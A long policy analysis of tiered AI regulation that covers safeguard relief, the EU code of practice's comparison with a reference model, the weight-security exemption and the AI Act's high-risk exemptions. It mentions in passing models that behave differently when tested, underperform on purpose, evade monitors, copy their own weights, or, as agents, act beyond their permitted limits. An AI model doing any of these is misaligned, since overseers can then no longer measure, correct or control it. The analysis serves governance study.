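# Relaxing safeguards for low-risk AI models: how tiered rules grant relief, and which hazards it should cover

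## How tiered rules decide which AI models need fewer safeguards

Tiered regulation sorts AI models, and the products that companies build on them, into classes, or tiers, by estimated risk and sets different duties for each tier. A homework chatbot might be in a tier with almost no duties, while the developer of a model that can redesign viruses might have to guard it against theft and let outsiders test it before release.

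Risk-based regulation is older than AI law. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers proposed it as a remedy for over-regulation. Regulators would focus their limited time on the worst risks and interfere less with low-risk firms. Food, banking and environmental regulators adopted it. In EU meat inspection, for example, inspectors look for signs of danger to consumers, such as *Salmonella*, and any animal or carcass that shows one gets a further examination.

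The approach also has a legal basis in Europe. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the principle of proportionality in the EU treaties, which bars the EU from doing more than its objectives require. The EU's AI Act of 2024 accordingly ties its rules to the "intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems can create.

Sorting AI models by risk requires someone to estimate that risk. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Ebers distinguishes risk from uncertainty, where people know of a possible harm but cannot quantify it, and from "unknown unknowns", where nobody suspects a harm. Fry argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties more than risks, because nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the outcomes are. Ebers accepts that such dangers are a weakness of sorting by risk and thinks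 the method usually needs other rules alongside it, but he does not see this as a reason to abandon it.

### What a grant of relief consists of

Relief means removing or reducing a developer's duty to apply safeguards because a model, system or component looks low-risk. Safeguards are measures that the developer must take before or during deployment, such as filters against misuse, outside testing, incident reporting, or security for the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

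A grant of relief has four parts. Suppose a law covers all models above a certain amount of training compute, the total arithmetic used in training. That amount is the *trigger*, the measurement that places something in a tier. In the *assessment*, a developer examines one such model for its ability to help with biological weapons and finds almost none. The law then lets the developer switch off the model's filter on biology questions, so filtering is the *duty lifted*. The developer must turn the filter back on if it retrains the model on virology papers, or if users discover an ability that the tests missed. These are *lapse conditions*, changes or findings that end relief and restore the full duties.

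Real rules vary in all of these respects. In some, a test result serves as both trigger and assessment. In others, the developer shows that a newer model is no more dangerous than a reference model, which has already been accepted. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together, demonstrates that Opus is safe, and applies similar protections to the two smaller models.

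Rules also differ in how many safeguards they let a developer drop. Suppose tests show that a model poses little biological risk, but nobody has tested its hacking ability. Under hazard-by-hazard relief, the developer may drop the biology filter but must keep the safeguards against using the model to hack. Under whole-model relief, the developer may drop both, because the whole model now counts as low-risk.

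The biology filter is a specific safeguard because it addresses one hazard, while incident reporting is a general one because it addresses many. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, defends incident reporting because it can reveal new sources of harm that no regulator specified in advance, as reporting systems for aircraft and vaccines already do. The report also briefly suggests, as an incentive to test, that developers might be exempted from mandatory reporting if they do enough testing before release and publish a summary. But developers test for dangers that somebody has already named, so the exemption would remove the safeguard best suited to finding the dangers their tests missed.

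### What each trigger can say about a hazard

Training compute is the most common trigger in AI law, and the EU sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate it before training, and it roughly tracks a model's general capability. It does not show whether a particular model is good at chemistry or at deception. Even the rough link to capability has weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding while almost certainly staying below the 10^26 operations that a Californian bill had used as its threshold. It belonged to a family of models that gain ability from extra computing when they answer a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing thresholds and found that no regime imposes duties based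 on this computing. Regulators also cannot easily check the training compute figure, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a general reliance on figures that developers report themselves.

There is still a serious argument for a compute threshold, because it covers every model above it, including those with hazards nobody has tested for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the primary trigger because they cannot account for every danger an advanced system might pose. This is a good reason to use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, as the California working group would, but a poor reason to treat a model below the threshold as safe in any particular respect.

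Test results, by contrast, measure a specific hazard directly but give no information about others. The California report draws an analogy to the American limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million in any accessible part. A toy that meets this limit will not poison a child with lead, but the lead test does not check whether a child could choke on it. Test results are also available only after development, so they cannot trigger duties about how to train a model. Developers' own safety frameworks still rely on them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability thresholds at which stronger security and deployment controls apply.

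Intended use helps a regulator judge risk when the use is narrow. If an employer buys software to rank job applicants, the regulator knows who could be harmed, and how, before anyone tests it. Ebers prefers this kind of trigger and argues that a truly risk-based law regulates applications rather than the technology. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A regulator who knows that one customer screens applicants with it still doesn't know what another could do with it in a laboratory.

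Developer size, whether measured by staff, revenue or spending, is the trigger least connected to any particular hazard. Small-business exemptions exist because small firms struggle with paperwork, and the California report warns that such a trigger could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a very influential model, while catching large firms that merely experiment with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan defend a different version, based on annual spending on AI research. They argue that rules aimed at the company can cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an insider who sabotages safety systems. The weak connection to particular hazards therefore does little harm when the trigger imposes broad duties, but more when a company's size becomes grounds for lifting duties.

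### How a hazard escapes assessment

An assessment uses a hazard list, the dangers that a rule or framework names and requires developers to assess. It can examine a model or a system, and people often confuse the two. A model is the trained network. A system is a product built on it, perhaps with web access, other software and several models working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that capabilities and risks increasingly come from the rest of the system as well as from the model. A model with a browser and a company credit card poses more problems than the same model when it only writes text, so testing the model alone may reveal little about the product.

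What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do. A capability evaluation tries to elicit a model's best performance on a task that leads towards a named harm, while propensity is how the model usually behaves without that effort. A model may be able to write a working computer virus but almost always decline, while a model that is mediocre at most things may be prone to deceiving its users. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) asked developers to examine both dangerous capabilities and "controllability", meaning how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. They expected controllability to be harder to evaluate.

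Hazards slip past such assessments in three ways.

A model may pose a danger that is not on the list. For example, a list that names biological weapons and cyberattacks leaves out a chatbot's effect on users who are losing touch with reality. Better tests don't help with these unlisted hazards, because there is no test to improve, but a duty to search for them does. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI compile their own list from broad types of risk, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Anderljung and colleagues considered a list that an expert regulator would keep up to date, but worried that it would be too rigid for the pace of AI and that regulators would broaden it over time. General safeguards also help, because they do not depend on the list.

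A danger can also be on the list but go untested, perhaps because nobody knows how to test for it. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report in *Risk Tiers*, from a meeting of experts in Oxford, that the severity of losing control of an AI system is difficult to estimate, and that damage to the information environment seems impossible to model quantitatively. The remedy is to run the missing test or, where none exists, to find another basis for judgement, since a longer list would not help. Caputo and colleagues suggest that risk managers work through representative scenarios of harm. Until someone does this or runs the test, the risk is unknown rather than low.

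The third case is the hardest to notice because the model was tested for the danger and passed, but the test was poor. Caputo and colleagues note that capability evaluations set only a lower bound on what a model can do. Evaluations can also miss dangers in models with "jagged" abilities, which are strong in one task and weak in a closely related one. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press notice about an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Adding hazards to the list or demanding more tests of the same quality will not fix this, but better testers might. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside experts with enough skill, time and access to the model, and warned that shallow audits create false assurance.

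The term *untested hazard* covers all three cases. It means a danger, listed or not, for which the model has not been adequately assessed. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says the Bengio review recommends layering threat modelling to find vulnerabilities, capability evaluations, and incident reporting to gather further evidence. This layering makes sense because the gaps have different causes.

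### The 2023 proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation* sets out one of the early detailed versions of relief for AI models. Its 24 authors came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. No model deployed at the time appeared to them to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. They wanted rules for "frontier" models, highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have such capabilities, and suggested initially identifying them by a very large amount of training compute. How a developer could deploy a frontier model would then depend on its assessed risk.

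| Assessed risk to public safety | Deployment rule | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | No extra restrictions from frontier regulation; other AI rules still apply | Chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones |
| No severe risk discovered, but notable uncertainty | Careful monitoring, and limits on transfer of the weights to high-risk parties | Assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature at a human level, without novel insights |
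| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Strong guardrails, such as identity checks on users and bans on certain applications | Assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | No deployment; secure the model and consider deleting it | Assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

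A model in the top row is exempt from every additional deployment restriction in the frontier regime, but other laws, such as those on discrimination, would still apply. A model qualifies only if its use is "incredibly unlikely" to pose severe risks, even if people later find ways to make it substantially more capable. The exemption could lapse, so developers would repeat a light version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. They would also collect incident reports and promptly change the model's guardrails if it moved to a different risk level.

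The row below it separates models that assessors have found safe from those in which they have only found nothing wrong, a distinction that simpler schemes lack. But the separation is temporary, because a model could move up to "no severe risk" after a monitoring period of perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk. How much that period proves depends on what is monitored, and the proposal focuses mainly on new techniques that make a deployed model more capable. All four examples also describe models by what they can do in biology. They are illustrations, not finished assessments, but even the harmless chatbot in the top row is placed there on biology alone, and the table doesn't mention its other abilities.

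Policymakers soon began putting the proposal's ideas into practice. Markus Anderljung later served as a vice-chair in the group that drafted the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). By August 2026, three American states had enacted laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

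Tiered rules must specify whether a developer whose model tests as low-risk for a list of hazards should also be free of safeguards against hazards that were left off the list, not tested, or tested poorly. Nobody can test for everything, so if relief required a complete assessment, developers of harmless models would have to keep every safeguard indefinitely. But granting relief without regard to the gaps may remove protection against the hazards that are least understood. A rule between these extremes has to define which safeguards to lift, what evidence to require, and what should cause the safeguards to be restored.

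## The EU code of practice: lighter duties for models similar to an accepted one

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a company skip some duties for a new model if it can show that the model is no more dangerous than an accepted older one. For the most important of these duties, the company has to make the comparison separately for each hazard.

### Which models the code covers

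The AI Act puts duties on *providers*, roughly the companies that develop a model and offer it in the EU. All providers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, must document these models and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models from theft. Samwald and colleagues wrote the code's safety chapter as a guide to meeting these further duties.

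The Act calls the most advanced models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the field progresses. According to the European Commission, the law currently presumes such capabilities in any model that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train.

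A provider can contest this presumption. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turns out to be mediocre. *Article 52* of the Act requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, the company may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It has to prove this, most obviously with benchmark results that put the model well behind the leading models. Filters and other safeguards do not count, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

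If the company wins, every systemic-risk duty for the model ends at once. The evidence for this whole-model relief can consist entirely of general capability scores, without any test for manipulation or cyberattacks. The relief can lapse, because the company must notify the Commission again if the model changes substantially. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

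The code's own relief applies to models that remain in the systemic-risk group. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a provider has obeyed the law, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

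### The hazard list

The chapter's hazard list has a fixed part and a part that each company fills in for itself. Four specified risks make up the fixed part, and a company must assess them for every model the chapter covers:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks* come from a model that enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain.
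- *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence* covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation* means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through personalised deception over many conversations.

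The company finds the other risks through a structured search. It first lists risks that might come from the model under five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples ranging from major accidents and discrimination to public mental health, concentration of power and animal welfare. The company must consider past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

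The company then examines where each risk might come from. The chapter lists as possible sources 14 capabilities, ten propensities (such as a tendency to break the law or to collude with other AI models), and 13 other factors (such as the number of users and access to tools). Finally, the company keeps the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

A company could use this search to find hazards that a fixed list would miss. For example, harm from a chatbot to users who are losing touch with reality falls under public mental health. But a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so if older and weaker chatbots cause the same harm, a company could conclude that the risk is not systemic and drop it, however many people it affects. The company makes this decision itself, although it must describe its search to the AI Office.

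For each risk on the final list, the company writes scenarios in which the harm might occur, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The company then decides whether each risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and may release the model only if every risk is acceptable. It submits the results to the AI Office in a *Model Report*.

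### How a model qualifies for relief

Appendix 2 of the chapter defines two kinds of status. A *safe reference model* is one the company may use for comparison, and a *similarly safe or safer model* gets relief because it compares well. A model holds either status only "with regard to a systemic risk", so it can be a reference for biology without being one for cyberattacks.

A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

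1. The model reached the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for a company's own models, and for any other model if the company has access to everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
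3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

A newer model needs a completed assessment to meet the first condition, but an older one qualifies by its release date alone. Under the second condition, companies will probably compare mostly their own models, as in the example of Anthropic's large and small models, because they rarely know as much about a competitor's.

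The new model also has to meet three conditions:

1. After searching for risks, the company does not foresee any materially different scenario for this risk compared with the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art. The company may disregard a small increase in ability if it does not materially increase the risk.
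3. The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the new model is riskier.

The conditions cover different ways a comparison can go wrong. Suppose two models score the same on a hacking benchmark, but the newer one can operate a web browser. The benchmark would not reveal this difference, but under the third condition the company must consider it. The first condition covers new ways of using a model, even when its abilities are the same. The company must leave a margin for measurement error and missing information when it applies the benchmark and known-difference conditions, or judges how well it knows the reference model.

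The comparison also applies to individual versions of a model. If a company offers the same model with different tools or safeguards, the chapter's glossary treats each of these as a separate version for this purpose. A version without web access can therefore qualify even if the version with web access does not.

No regulator has to approve the comparison in advance. The company reaches its own conclusion and justifies it in the Model Report.

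### Which duties fall away

The chapter attaches five waivers to the status of a similarly safe or safer model, and they differ in scope:

| Duty | When the company may skip it |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Give outside evaluators free access to the model after release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Update the Model Report at least every six months | Only if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
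| Publish a summary of the Model Report | If the model is "similarly safe or safer", with no mention of how many risks |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | If all the company's models are "similarly safe or safer", again with no mention of how many risks |

The first two waivers apply hazard by hazard. If a model qualifies on cyber offence but not on biology, outsiders must still examine its biological abilities. After release, they get access to the version most capable in the area of concern, its written reasoning where available, and a version with as few safeguards as possible, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

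The third waiver is stricter because a Model Report covers all of a model's risks. If one risk fails the comparison, the company has to keep the whole report current. But "every identified risk" depends on the company's own search. A more thorough company that finds seven risks has to pass three more comparisons than one that finds only the four specified risks. The rule therefore slightly rewards a less careful search, although the AI Office can read how the company searched.

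The publication waivers are harder to interpret. A model counts as similarly safe only with regard to a particular risk, and the code does not specify whether qualifying on one risk is enough for a waiver. If it is, a company could withhold its entire report from the public because its model qualified on biological risk alone. The stricter reading, that the model must qualify on every identified risk, makes more sense, partly because signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. Even under that reading, companies must publish only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a risk.

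The company must still evaluate the model itself, apply safeguards, monitor the model after release and submit a Model Report, whatever the result of the comparison. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if the model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days if it contributes to a death.

The relief is thus fairly modest, but it especially reduces outside checks. Once a company decides that its new model is no more dangerous than the old one, outsiders no longer have to look for evidence that the company is wrong. This saves duplicated work if the comparison is right, but the people most likely to notice a mistake may not have had access to the model.

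### A security exemption that ignores hazards

Commitment 6 of the same chapter requires companies to protect their models' weights from theft and leaks, for example with encryption, access controls and background checks on staff. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

The exemption is sensible because a thief has little to gain from stealing a model when a better one is available for free. The comparison model is also unlikely to disappear and end the exemption, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

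But the test compares overall capabilities and doesn't refer to any hazard. Suppose a company trains a model on virology papers. It is worse than a downloadable model at programming, mathematics and languages, but better at redesigning viruses. Because it is inferior overall, the company could leave its weights unprotected, even though a thief would gain the ability that matters most. The text could also mean that the model must be inferior in every capability, which would solve this problem. The downloadable model also doesn't have to be safe, or even assessed.

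The exemption also lifts security duties that guard against more than theft. One of these is to isolate a model from other systems, which reduces the risk that it copies its own weights elsewhere. That risk depends on the model's propensities as well as its abilities, so a weaker model that tends to evade its operators may need isolation more than a stronger one that does not. The company would still have to address loss of control under the chapter's separate safety rules, but isolation would no longer be compulsory.

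### An example with two models

Suppose a company already sells a model called Large, mainly to software firms. Large has passed a full assessment and is a safe reference model for all four specified risks. The company now wants to release a cheaper model, Small, and its search for other risks finds none. It runs the same benchmarks on both models, with the following invented scores out of 100:

| Benchmark | Specified risk | Large | Small |
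|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing failed biology experiments | CBRN | 61 | 52 |
| Planning chemical syntheses | CBRN | 47 | 44 |
| Exploiting software flaws | Cyber offence | 55 | 38 |
| Evading a monitoring program | Loss of control | 22 | 20 |
| Changing opinions in simulated chats | Harmful manipulation | 40 | 37 |

Small scores lower on every test, so it meets the benchmark condition in every case. On CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, the company finds no new scenario and no important difference between the models, so Small qualifies.

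Manipulation is different because of how the company plans to sell Small. Its low price makes it attractive for companion apps, where the model talks to the same person every day and remembers earlier conversations. A political group could use thousands of these companions to manipulate lonely voters for months before an election. The company never had to consider this for Large, which its customers use to write code. Small therefore fails the first condition for manipulation, even though it is slightly less persuasive than Large.

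The company must hire independent evaluators to test Small for manipulation and give outside evaluators access to study that risk after release. It can skip both duties for the other three risks, but it must still run its own evaluations for all four, apply safeguards, write the Model Report and report incidents.

The six-monthly update applies only to a company's most capable models on the market, so Small is exempt while Large is on sale. If the company withdraws Large, Small becomes its most capable model, and its failure in the comparison on manipulation is enough for the duty to apply. Under the strict reading, the company may also have to publish a summary of its findings. Under the generous reading, it could withhold the summary because Small passed the comparison on the other risks, and the public might never learn about the election scenario.

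The third condition concerns whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that "the systemic risks" of the new model, in the plural, have materially increased. On a literal reading, Small could lose its status on biology and cyber offence as well if only its manipulation risk had seriously increased. That would largely defeat the purpose of granting status one risk at a time, so it is more plausible that the condition applies to each risk separately, but the drafters could have made this clearer.

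The comparison also doesn't help with a danger missing from the company's list. If the companions make some users dependent on them and the company's search overlooked this, nobody compares the two models on dependence and no outsider has to test for it. The company would have to learn of the problem through monitoring, user complaints or incident reports, which is one reason it matters that those duties remain.

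### When the reference model loses its status

Suppose researchers discover in March that Large can break into the control software of power stations, an ability its tests missed. The company now has reasonable grounds to think that Large's cyber risk is unacceptable, so Large stops being a safe reference model for that risk.

Small doesn't lose its relief immediately. The company has six months to either find another reference model with which Small compares well or apply to Small all the duties it had skipped because of Small's status. Outside evaluators therefore might not have to examine Small for cyber offence until September.

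Six months is long compared with the chapter's other deadlines. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, within five days of learning that its model was involved. If Large is involved in a serious incident or near miss, that is also grounds for updating Small's Model Report within a reasonable time, because the chapter counts a reference model as a "similar model".

The grace period makes sense when the reference model fails for a reason unrelated to the new model, such as the removal of Large's safeguards. It makes less sense when a discovery about Large probably applies to Small too. If the company trained Small to imitate Large, Small may well have the same ability to attack power stations. The company would then have reasonable grounds to doubt Small directly, so Small would fail its own third condition, for which Appendix 2 provides no grace period. But a company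 that wanted more time could describe the problem as the loss of a reference model and claim the six months.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies use this relief. A company has to justify its comparison in the Model Report, but as the European Commission explains to providers, that report goes to the AI Office. The public sees a summary at most, and companies don't have to publish one for models that qualify as similarly safe.

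The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

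The AI Office sent its first written requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean that the Commission has found a breach. Appendix 2 allows companies to reduce outside evaluations and evaluators' access after release, so a company that relied on it would have to explain why when answering the requests about evaluations and monitoring.

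The Commission took a sharper tone in September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their permitted limits. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier telling reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These could matter for Appendix 2, because the Commission could repeat a company's comparison without relying on the company's own benchmark scores. By October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

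### How far the comparison can be trusted

One objection to Appendix 2 is that light-weight benchmarks are too weak to show that two models are equally safe. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature but finds that tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI tries to persuade another AI to transfer money to it. A model that scores slightly worse on this test may still be better at influencing voters. Vanschoren also warns that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms, and that many safety tests contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

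Although the benchmarks are light-weight, the company must try to draw out the model's full abilities when running them and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. It cannot base this comparison on the "lighter-touch" evaluations that the chapter allows during development. It must also meet the other two conditions and carry out its own evaluation of the new model, so the benchmarks only help to decide whether outsiders must examine the model too.

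This defence is fairly convincing for cyber offence, where a company can choose from many established tests. It is weaker for manipulation and loss of control, where good tests are scarce. That shortage makes the benchmark comparison least informative for these hazards and also limits the company's own evaluation, so an outsider with a different approach would be especially useful here.

Using older models as references is harder to defend. A model on sale before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the code. The Commission also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line with the Act. Until then, a company can justify skipping an outside evaluation by citing a model that has not yet been assessed itself.

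There are still reasons to accept older models. When the code took effect, no model had completed the code's assessment process, so without this clause new models would have had nothing to be compared with. Older models also have a record of real use, and a new model that is no more capable adds little to the danger that already exists. The clause also matters less over time, because a new model cannot use the models of mid-2025 as references if it clearly outperforms them on the relevant tests.

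But a record of real use is much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. A year on the market would probably reveal that a chatbot often gave users dangerous medical advice, but it might not reveal that the chatbot could help one skilled person in ten million build a biological weapon. The remaining condition, that there are no reasonable grounds to think the old model's risks are unacceptable, does little to fix this, because a company that never looked for such grounds is unlikely to have any. Appendix 2 sets no end date for the clause. Adding one would help, and the 2027 deadline would be a natural choice.

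Small increases in ability could also add up. Appendix 2 does not prevent a similarly safe model from later becoming a reference itself, once it has completed the full process. Suppose each new model scores two points higher than the last on a biology benchmark, and the company dismisses each increase as minor. After five new models the score has risen by ten points, and outsiders may have tested only the original for biological risk. The company would be applying the rule badly, because the safety margin should account for such uncertainty. But requiring companies to compare every model with one that outsiders had tested would prevent the problem more reliably.

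Vanschoren's main proposal concerns an earlier stage, the decision about which models belong in the systemic-risk group. Vanschoren argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still have dangerous tendencies. The proposal therefore has two triggers, one based on capability benchmarks and the other on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour. It refers to the third draft of the code. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study, but neither the Centre nor the Commission has adopted the proposal.

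Testing would happen in two stages to limit its cost. All general-purpose models would first take relatively cheap tests of general capability, and tests for manipulation and loss of control that might use simulated conversations. A model that scored low and showed no warning signs would usually be exempt from further testing, unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field such as medicine. The others would then take more demanding tests for particular hazards, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Experts would set the thresholds, and Vanschoren suggests that regulators update the benchmarks about every six months.

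This staged process would improve on a compute threshold, but it would still let some models through on the wrong evidence. The first stage has special tests for manipulation and loss of control but none for biology or hacking, although Vanschoren points out that a general reasoning benchmark might not reveal an ability to produce dangerous biological information. A model with modest general scores but unusual skill in virology could leave the process before anyone tested that skill. Adding short biology and hacking tests to the first stage would close much of this gap, and benchmarks for hacking already exist.

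## The EU AI Act: listed high-risk uses that can be exempted

The AI Act has a separate scheme for AI systems, the products that companies build on models, and it classifies them mainly by intended use. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that only performs a minor task, without first testing it for any hazard.

Most of the detail on how this works comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only this draft, on 19 May. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission took comments until 23 July and has promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.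 The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. In employment, for instance, the list includes software that filters job applications but not software that tracks a company's reputation as an employer.

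A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that a third party must check before it is sold. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not cover these systems.

The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers of high-risk systems to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. They must also examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, test their systems against metrics chosen in advance, and consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups.

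The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas. An AI companion that makes lonely users dependent on it seems to fall outside all of them, so the Commission could not add it, even after a series of serious incidents. The EU's legislators would have to change the law.

A system's intended use is whatever its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission proposes that when a provider markets a general-purpose assistant for every kind of work, the high-risk uses count as intended unless all the provider's materials consistently exclude them. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements show the assistant ranking job applicants.

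### The four conditions for exemption

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. In practice, the provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below follow the Commission's draft.

| Condition | System that qualifies | Change that would disqualify it |
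|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Judges which applicants are suitable |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Flags errors and contradictions in a finished decision | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Looks for inconsistencies in officials' past eligibility checks | Proposes outcomes for current cases |
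| Prepares for an assessment | Gives an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommends whether to grant the benefit |

The condition on past decisions is the most permissive, because the system's findings may lead a person to reverse a decision. But the person must have finished the original assessment before the system examines it, and must then properly review any discrepancy the system finds. A teacher who learns that she marked one class more harshly than another can regrade the papers, but the software can't propose the new grades.

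Human involvement alone does not make a system exempt. A tool that ranks job applicants stays high-risk even if recruiters may override every ranking, because the ranking is the main input to their decision. A provider also cannot split a hiring system into small modules and exempt them one by one, because the Commission assesses components that jointly influence a decision as a single system. It applies the same principle to groups of AI agents. According to the law firm Freshfields, only genuinely separable components with minor functions can stay outside the high-risk tier.

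None of the conditions requires the provider to measure harm. The European Commission states that there is no risk assessment beyond the four conditions, and that a system can qualify even if some risks remain. Proving that a ranking tool's rankings are fair therefore doesn't exempt it, and the provider of a filing tool doesn't have to prove that the filing is harmless.

A good argument for this approach is that a system that can't influence who gets a job can't cause discriminatory hiring decisions, whether or not anyone has tested it for bias. Unlike a test result, a lack of influence rules out every harm that a biased or mistaken decision could cause, including harms nobody thought of.

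The argument doesn't cover harms that arise in other ways. One of the Commission's exempt systems schedules job interviews and records whether an applicant needs, for example, a sign language interpreter. The system has no role in choosing candidates, but it could leak information about their disabilities. Data protection law still gives applicants some protection, but the exemption removes the AI Act's own duty to look for risks.

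### Systems that profile people

A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition from EU data protection law, which says profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Using people's records to predict who will be a reliable employee is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be.

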